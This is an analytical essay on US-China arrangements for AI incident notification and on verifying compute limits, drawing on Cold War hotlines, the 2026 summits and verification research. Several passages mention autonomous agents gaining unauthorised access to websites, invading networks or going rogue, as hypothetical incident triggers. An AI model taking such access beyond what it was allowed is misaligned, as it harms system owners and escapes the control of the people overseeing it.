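On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Egypt was already claiming that American planes had joined Israel's attack on Egypt, so Moscow could easily have misread the flight. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate and asked him to inform the proper parties. Kosygin soon replied that he had passed the message to the Egyptian president. Soviet ships were following the American fleet closely, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on Johnson's word.

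Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten action, including military action, if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria. Johnson replied that Washington was pressing Israel to stop, and moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold the same day. The line carried threats as well as explanations and did not make the two governments friendlier, but each leader knew the messages came from the other and could read them before deciding what to do.

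In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The promise covers a narrow subject that officials on both sides understood. A similar promise about AI would be harder to define because AI incidents have no equally obvious boundary.

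The leaders' hotline was poorly suited to routine business, so in 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle it. The centers, one in each capital, are staffed around the clock and exchange formal notices in agreed formats about matters such as missile launches and, later, the movements and inspections required by arms treaties. Under New START alone, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. Moscow said it would still announce its ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

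Nearly all those notices were routine, and that was useful because an officer who reads launch notices every week knows what an ordinary one looks like and will spot an odd one. The two governments could also use the centres for new subjects. In 2013 they agreed to include serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but the channel gave Washington no way to force an admission.

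### Calls that Beijing did not take

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three Chinese journalists. The American government said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for several days. Many Chinese people never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

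On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged surveillance plane landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours he could not get anyone senior to return his calls.

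The American and Chinese defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but officials normally arrange calls in advance, so either side can decline. On 4 February 2023, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence ministers immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a suitable atmosphere for a call. Beijing had already cut military contacts over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, reports that the two governments agreed to restore the line in November 2023 but used it little.

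Chinese officers sometimes take calls from their American counterparts. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw intelligence suggesting that China feared an American attack. He told the Senate the following year that he had called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that the United States would not attack.

Several differences could explain why the Moscow line worked when calls to Beijing often failed. A teleprinter message arrives even if the recipient does not want to talk, and the duty officer only has to pass it to superiors. Someone who answers a telephone has to say something, which is risky for an official whose leaders have not yet agreed on a position. The Moscow link was in use every hour, and both governments kept it open even when relations were bad. Beijing has treated military contact as something it may withdraw to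 show displeasure, and its silence after the balloon incident was deliberate.

The stakes were also higher in 1967, when American and Soviet ships were in the same sea during a war between their friends, and silence could have done both sides great harm within hours. In 2001 and 2023 neither government expected a war, so Beijing risked little by staying silent, and it also considered itself the injured party. Milley's call was useful to the Chinese side because it addressed a fear they already had.

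There are too few cases to say which difference matters most, and the 1999 and 2001 calls are an imperfect test of a staffed text link to Beijing, since neither used one. Still, an AI line would work better in writing, with duty officers at both ends. Its hardest test would come in cases like Belgrade, when one side has been harmed, is angry, and does not believe the harm was accidental.

### How the 2026 agreement came about

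U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua.

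Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on the incident line in September, in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi came to Washington. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said on 24 September that the two countries' trade teams had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their eighth round of talks, in the United States, according to 秦 (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. This quickly gave the subject senior backers, but it also tied AI safety to tariffs and chip sales, so a quarrel over trade could interrupt work on AI safety, much as a quarrel over Taiwan interrupted the military contacts in 2022.

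Xi's visit ended on Friday 25 September. That day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced before the summit that they planned an incident line. The White House published its list of outcomes late that night, and the Chinese State Council published its own on Saturday.

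The two texts differ slightly. According to the White House, the two countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November". According to the Chinese version, they agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November". Both governments said they had agreed to establish the incident line, so it did not yet exist.

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), though the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is harmless in a speech, but a Chinese duty officer who received a warning about an "SI incident" could imagine something much worse than an agent loose in a statistics website. The two sides could agree on a shared glossary in advance, so that they don't discover the problem while exchanging messages, as the operators did with "Comrade Kosygin".

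Chinese officials were cautious afterwards. On 28 September, a reporter suggested to the foreign ministry that the arrangement followed the American preference for narrow warning mechanisms over broad rules. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking with Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). On 8 October, spokeswoman Mao Ning would not say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and referred the question to the department in charge, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported.

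Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), and he warned against illusions about their differences. The line would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, but Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention model testing.

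### The Shenzhen understanding and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The understanding that humans must take part in military decisions comes from Bessent's description of that meeting on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule is broader, since it would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin an operation.

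The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 agreement covered much less, but both governments announced it and its subject was clear.

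The understanding might still affect whether an explanation is believed. If both sides have promised that a human will take part in major operations, a government that blames its machine for an attack is admitting that it broke the promise. The embarrassment of admitting this would discourage lying, which makes the explanation slightly more believable, but it might also persuade an honest government to say nothing.

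According to udn, a Taiwanese newspaper, both sides had confirmed the November meeting of the AI dialogue for the 27th, and preparations were under way through the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is uncertain whether it took place. There was also no sign that it had settled any of the open questions about the incident line.

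The armed forces were making some progress of their own. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval and air officers discussed unsafe encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that they were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that disagreements among Trump administration officials had slowed progress. Neither meeting was about AI, but an AI system that disrupted a warship or a radar would concern these officers before it concerned Treasury officials.

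### What would count as an incident

No public document defines what counts as an AI incident for the line. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts quoted by VOA suggest quite different tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson says the two leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

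The next table applies these tests to events that might cross the border between the two countries.

| Event | Notify if unauthorised access is enough | Notify if serious harm is required | Tell the leaders at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens closed pages of a health statistics site | Yes | No | No |
| An agent shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| An agent enters a missile-warning network and changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
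| An agent invents identities and deceives people, without a break-in | No | Perhaps | No |

The missile-warning case shows the weakness of a test based on harm. An intrusion that damaged nothing would not require notice, yet it is the one most likely to frighten the other government, because an attack might begin the same way. A test based on access would cover it, but could produce a great many notices once millions of agents are working online. Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar problem by using separate channels for routine notices and leaders' messages. An AI arrangement could likewise send reports of ordinary break-ins to a technical office and reserve the urgent line for anything that touched military command or threatened lives.

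The governments have not announced who would staff such an office. Triolo thinks it would need technical specialists, perhaps from the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or from new regulators. A finance ministry is an odd choice to run a line that must be answered at any hour. The governments also have not said what either side should do after an alert, which may matter more than the alert itself. The recipient would want to know how to recognise the agent, whether the developer could switch it off, and when to expect the next message.

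Company reporting is another gap. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Some Chinese specialists would welcome such rules. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that AI could have safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong was arguing against American executives' calls to slow AI down, so reporting may appeal to people in Beijing who would reject a limit on development. Aviation is a good model in one respect, since pilots and airlines report near misses as well as crashes. But an AI company might expect a foreign government to read its reports, which an airline reporting a near miss usually doesn't.

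### Designs for the line

The most detailed proposal comes from IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body through which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, from both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence channels would handle military AI that acts in the physical world.

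IAPS's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea and in the air. Those talks continued in Shanghai in November 2026. IAPS concludes from such precedents that talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. But the 2001 collision happened three years after the agreement took effect, and Beijing suspended the meetings for more than a year after Pelosi's visit. Regular meetings can teach officers how the other side thinks, but they did not guarantee that anyone would answer in an emergency. The most useful part of IAPS's proposal may be its plan to review incidents afterwards, because the two governments would learn from each review which step had failed.

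CSIS is more concerned with AI in military and crisis decisions. Jensen and Atalan want a standing channel for these decisions, but they would start with a narrower commitment to test any AI that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it. The tests would look for a bias towards escalation or against particular countries, invented facts, vulnerability to manipulation, and a failure to leave decisions to people. Neither government would have to share model weights, source code or classified data. If the tests worked, the governments would have fewer machine errors to explain to each other.

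The CSIS case rests partly on a benchmark of foreign-policy crises with 66,473 data points, in which the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. Jensen and Atalan present escalation mainly as a problem with Chinese models, although their own summary puts the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at about the same level. Beijing would surely notice this inconsistency. Developers have also long since replaced all three models. Governments would accept the tests more readily if each ran the same ones on its own systems.

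Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue in their paper's title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The hourly tests on the Moscow link support their argument. RAND's players realised that rogue agents might already have compromised the ordinary networks between Washington and Beijing, so a line for reporting runaway AI should not depend on equipment that the AI could reach. The institute's CATALINK project would address this worry by building a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

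In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao Qian calls for stronger communication on major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Sun Chenghao, a colleague at Tsinghua, favors moving more slowly on military matters. He thinks nuclear and other strategic weapons are too sensitive for much openness soon, and prefers building on agreed principles to rushing into military talks or technical cooperation. He suggests that retired officers and scholars could work on details in unofficial meetings while governments focus on civilian risks such as loss of control over AI systems.

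Sun's order is nearly the reverse of the CSIS plan, which starts with military systems. It is probably easier to negotiate, and it fits the incidents so far, all of them on civilian systems. But a government that finds an agent in its power grid can't know at first whether it is a civilian accident or a military attack. If the civilian office had no connection to the defence ministry, its explanation could fail to reach the officers preparing a response, much as Norway's notice reached Moscow but not the radar crews tracking the rocket. Godek and Elmgren's mixed subgroups would reduce that risk if both armed forces agreed to take part.

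## Checking what a rival's AI projects are doing

If the incident line worked and Beijing used it to tell Washington that nobody in China was carrying out a training run above an agreed size, American officials would still have to find out whether that was true. Chinese officials would have to do the same if Washington sent them that message.

The size of a training run is normally measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train. An American export framework of 2025, since abandoned, set its threshold at 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, so an agreement with a similar threshold could involve hundreds of projects.

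*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared data centres are doing what it says they are, and be reasonably sure that it has no undeclared ones.

### Finding sites nobody has declared

The agreed size determines how big a hidden site would have to be to break the agreement. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At that speed, 100,000 of them would need 37 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A real training run would take longer because chips never sustain their top speed throughout, but newer chips are several times faster.

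The table below assumes, for illustration, that a country owns 2 million of the same chip. It shows how long the chips missing from the inspectors' count would take to reach each threshold.

| Share of chips inspectors can account for | Chips missing from the count | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100,000 | 37 days | 4 days |
| 99% | 20,000 | 6 months | 19 days |
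| 99.9% | 2,000 | 5 years | 6 months |

Accounting for 95% of a country's chips would be very difficult, and the remaining 5% could still be enough for a large violation. If the two sides lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, the uncounted share would have to shrink about tenfold to give the same assurance.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to concentrate on tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. But advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain that governments could watch. Inspectors would first find out where the chips are, either from a state's declaration and visits to its data centres or by monitoring chip factories, and would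 then keep track of them. On a visit, they would count the chips and install cameras to show whether any left the building. These visits could begin immediately because they require no new technology, only permission to enter.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, and replies to several servers narrow down the area. Inspectors would learn only the chip's approximate location, and they would not have to enter the site. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think protecting the key would probably take better security than existing chips have.

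The records Washington and Beijing could start from are incomplete. American companies know how many chips they have legally sold to Chinese customers, but not how many have been smuggled into China or made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make tracking easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which Washington could count only with access to the factories.

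A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone who can see how much electricity a region uses. With cooling, a current AI chip needs a kilowatt or more, so 100,000 chips need over 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A site with 5,000 chips needs only about as much as a large factory, so it is harder to pick out among the many factories in both countries. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because modest clusters, of 5,000 chips for example, could carry out a large training run together.

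Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger checks. Harack and colleagues see a state's own observations as useful mainly for testing whether the other side's declaration is complete. If Beijing declared forty sites and a satellite found another with the same type of cooling plant, Washington could at least ask about that site.

Secret projects also need people to build and run them. Baker and colleagues list three ways of learning from those people: programmes that encourage whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All three could start with relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

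Iraq shows how much a single source can matter. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq soon admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. A few years later another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the United States used his story to help justify its 2003 invasion.

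Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any of their methods, including those that rely on people, could verify compliance by itself. But Harack and colleagues consider checks on personnel too unreliable to support an agreement alone and would run them alongside technical checks. The second view seems safer for the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to Americans would risk prosecution as a spy, whatever a treaty had promised, so Washington could not conclude much from a lack of reports.

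### Accounting for the work at a declared site

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The data centre keeps a register of the work done on its chips. Inspectors test the register and add up the chip-hours they cannot verify. If those hours are too few for a run above the agreed size, the inspectors can accept the claim that no such run took place, so they don't have to verify every hour.

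For this claim, limiting the connections between chips might be simpler than checking what they compute. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends out little besides text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Better methods of training across slow links would weaken this check, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will find them.

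A state that wants to keep training models up to the agreed size would need to accept closer checks. There are four main ones.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What inspectors must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | The code, model and data on a chip | A signed record of what ran | The chip's design, its maker and its secret key | Some leading chips have useful features; new features would take several years |
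| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a group of servers | Short fingerprints of the data | The wiring and the barrier around the servers | Parts are on sale; a full system still needs building and hostile testing |
| Re-running samples | Stored records of work chosen at random | A match or a mismatch | The computers that repeat the work | Researchers have repeated a small model's work exactly; shared secure clusters are still proposals |
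| Power measurement | The electricity the chips use | A limit on how much work they did | The meter, and a separate check on the declared work | Laboratory measurements on one type of chip |

Chip attestation relies on security features inside the AI chip. The chip computes a hash of the data it has loaded, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The chip signs the hash with its secret key, and inspectors can later compare the signed record with what the data centre declared. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any.

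Its drawback is that both governments have to trust the chip. Beijing would rely on Nvidia and Washington on Huawei, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think features on some existing chips could allow a fairly quick start. Adding new features would probably require the manufacturers' help, and chips with those features would then take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute.

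The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a design that does without jointly trusted chips. In it, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have managed it only with extremely simple devices. The design instead adds equipment to existing data centres and has each government check the other's machines. It works in five steps:

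1. A glass splitter on the cable that joins a group of servers to the outside copies the light passing through it to a tap.
2. The tap computes hashes of the data and sends them to both governments. The data stay in the building.
3. The owner keeps the data and writes a list of what each stretch contained, such as an answer to a customer.
4. Inspectors later choose some stretches at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers in the same building.
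5. Those computers confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the computation, and compare the result with the record.

Because both governments already hold the hashes, the owner cannot secretly change the record before an inspection. There are at least three sets of isolated computers, so that each government and a third party has one it trusts, and a verdict is released only if all the sets agree. Harack and colleagues propose doing this checking in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together.

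Network taps are already common. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange, and telephone companies use taps for lawful wiretaps. But those companies have no reason to defeat their own taps. Between rival states, a tap works only as well as the barrier that forces all data through it, so Cankaya also requires guards or cameras, inspections and sensors around the servers.

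The taps are easiest to use where models are answering users, because a few hundred chips can do that work on their own and inspectors can put a small perimeter around them. Claims about training are harder to check, because a training run ties together many more chips, and inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap much faster internal connections. But chips that provably spent the month answering users were not training a model. The taps can therefore reduce the number of chips whose use is unexplained, even if they never capture a training run.

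To check a declared training run, inspectors can repeat part of it. The owner saves snapshots of the model during training, with the code and data that led from each one to the next. Inspectors choose a stretch, rerun the training from the earlier snapshot, and see whether it produces the later one.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round off numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Cankaya proposes that owners record the details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip was processing at the same time. Cankaya has used this information to reproduce a small language model's computations exactly, though the software is not yet efficient.

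### How many samples are enough

Repeating all of a data centre's work would take a second data centre, so the MIRI design depends on random sampling. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of a site's records are false, 300 checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the site, so auditing 100,000 chips need not cost much more than auditing 10,000.

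This is a very sensitive test of a claim about large training runs. If false records were spread evenly over the work, 0.1% of a site with 100,000 A100s would be the work of 100 chips, which would need about a century to reach 10²⁶ operations. Twelve smaller monthly audits, of 300 records each, would together have a 97% chance of catching a site with 0.1% false records, although a training run lasting weeks might end long before the twelfth.

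The formula assumes that the records cover all the work and that a check always exposes a false record. It also leaves out false alarms. If faulty memory or a software bug caused one honest record in 10,000 to fail to match, 3,000 checks would raise at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every bug as cheating, but that a cheat would have little to fear if it could blame every mismatch on a bug. More sampling can help tell bugs from cheating. In 3,000 checks, an honest site with a 0.01% error rate would average 0.3 mismatches, while a site with 0.1% false records would average more than 3. Inspectors should therefore draw another sample after one mismatch before they accuse anyone. Cankaya says the two sides would need an agreed procedure for determining whether a mismatch came from a fault or deliberate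 cheating, but does not offer one.

### What a power meter can show

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's electricity use should set an upper limit on how much work it can have done. A meter on the power supply sits outside the chip, so inspectors could add one to an existing data centre. One of Baker and colleagues' main methods in 2025 combined such sensors with re-running part of the declared work.

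In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since tested how useful the electricity reading is when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Mauricio Baker also led the 2025 report. The energy used per operation varies widely. On the A100 it ranged from less than 1 to almost 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). The same reading could therefore come from many different amounts of work.

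The main result is that inspectors who see a reading consistent with the declared work cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. That capacity is the number of operations the chip could have performed during the inspection period in the number format its owner declared. Hidden work can exceed it because chips perform simpler arithmetic faster than the declared kind.

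A cheat might not be able to hide that much in practice, because the calculation sets every uncertain quantity at the value that helps the cheat most, and there may be no real workload that combines all those values. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work on real chips, they got as much as 0.41 past the same test. The true worst case for their hardware lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

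The result assumes that the meter is accurate and beyond the owner's control, and that the declared work really ran in its declared number format. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so even the weak bound of 1.16 depends on some other check, such as re-running samples.

Each row below adds information to the rows above it, which lowers the bound. The last column scales each bound up to a site with 100,000 A100s running at top speed. Kimpson and colleagues do not do this scaling, so it is only a rough guide to what the numbers would mean for the claim.

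| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they cannot exclude | Time for that work to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 | 32 days |
| They also repeat the declared work on their own hardware | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Any hidden work resembles the real AI work in the study | 0.071 | 17 months |
| The chips were active for the whole period | 0.059 | 21 months |

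In the second row, repeating the work helps only if inspectors know how fast the original chips were running, because a chip's speed affects the energy each operation uses. Nobody has a deployable way to observe that speed without trusting the owner. Kimpson and colleagues say that without one, the bound stays at about 1. The third and fourth rows add assumptions about what a cheat would do rather than anything inspectors would see.

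When checking a claim about training, inspectors can reasonably assume that any hidden work would use 16-bit arithmetic, because developers train frontier models in that format. This assumption would lower the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23. With a threshold of 10²⁵, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and even in the most favourable row a forbidden run could be completed in about two months.

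Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from one type of chip and looked only at total energy, which they read from the chip's own counter. An inspector would use an outside meter, which would have its own errors. The pattern of power use over time might help distinguish training, which repeats in regular steps, from other work. For now, a meter looks like a modest addition to other checks, and basing an agreement on it would be unwise.

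### What the three designs promise, and when

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features on the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters, backed by re-running some of the computations. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they say that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of unsolved problems.

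The argument for using six layers is that they are largely independent. Two checks that each missed 30% of violations would together miss only 9% if they failed for unrelated reasons. But some of the layers share weaknesses. Taps and meters both require inspectors to have access to the same building, and all the human sources become less useful in a country that punishes people for talking. Taps and meters also cover only chips that inspectors already know about, so the search for hidden sites relies more on chip records and human sources.

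Harack and colleagues find that many international agreements on AI appear verifiable without speculative technology, and that some, such as a joint research fund, already are. They also find that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons will remain very hard to verify, and that early spending on research would make later agreements easier.

A claim about training runs falls between the first two groups. One assessment rates rules about computations in data centres as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and possibly after only a few. It also rates joint detection of AI emergencies, which matters for the incident line, as not verifiable now and only "maybe" in five years.

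They estimate that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while new features on the chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024, when they thought that most of the methods needed years of research, although one device that could be added to existing chips might be ready to install in less than two years.

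Cankaya aims for installation in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware under inspection and ideally less than 1%. The paper is a draft that Cankaya published partly to attract corrections. It leaves basic questions open, such as how to power the taps securely and what mix of traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre.

MIRI's design also requires the most detailed evidence. Like Harack and colleagues' second scheme, it takes hashes of network traffic, but Cankaya wants enough detail to identify every computation, arguing that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, reveal too little about what a state is doing.

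The shortest estimates cover only the equipment. The two governments would also have to agree on it, test it against each other's best hackers, and install it at every site large enough to matter. Even if they had begun at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, they would probably rely on visits, chip counts and human sources for the first year or two.

### When the agreed size stops meaning much

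Governments chose to measure AI training by the number of computing operations because operations leave evidence. They require chips, which inspectors can count, and time and electricity, which inspectors can at least estimate. But a rival fears what the finished model can do, and the number of operations is becoming a less reliable guide to that.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warned that better algorithms were reducing the amount a given capability requires. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today will require about 10²⁵ in two years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop will take one year.

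Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, once accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing used in training. Developers now also rely heavily on later training in reasoning, on artificial data, and on distillation from other models, and rules often don't count all of this work.

A training limit also doesn't cover the compute used to run the model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solved harder problems when allowed more compute during tests.

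In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. Under an agreement with a 10²⁶ threshold, a government could truthfully report no run above the threshold while one of its companies was training some of the best models in the world. Even perfect inspections would only confirm the report, so the rival would still have good reason to worry.

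Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson for domestic rules. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had described that threshold as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

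The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to rely on counting compute. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it really bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on such counts. One reply noted that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest may well have used more, and argued that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Another thought the news mainly meant that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed, so an international pause could not last as long. The first reply is a fair correction, but if compute requirements keep falling at the rates Epoch AI describes, it will be reassuring for only a year or two.

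Lowering the threshold every year would keep it closer to capability. But at 10²⁵, a hidden cluster a tenth of the size would be enough to break the agreement, and inspectors would have to visit more sites, including smaller ones.

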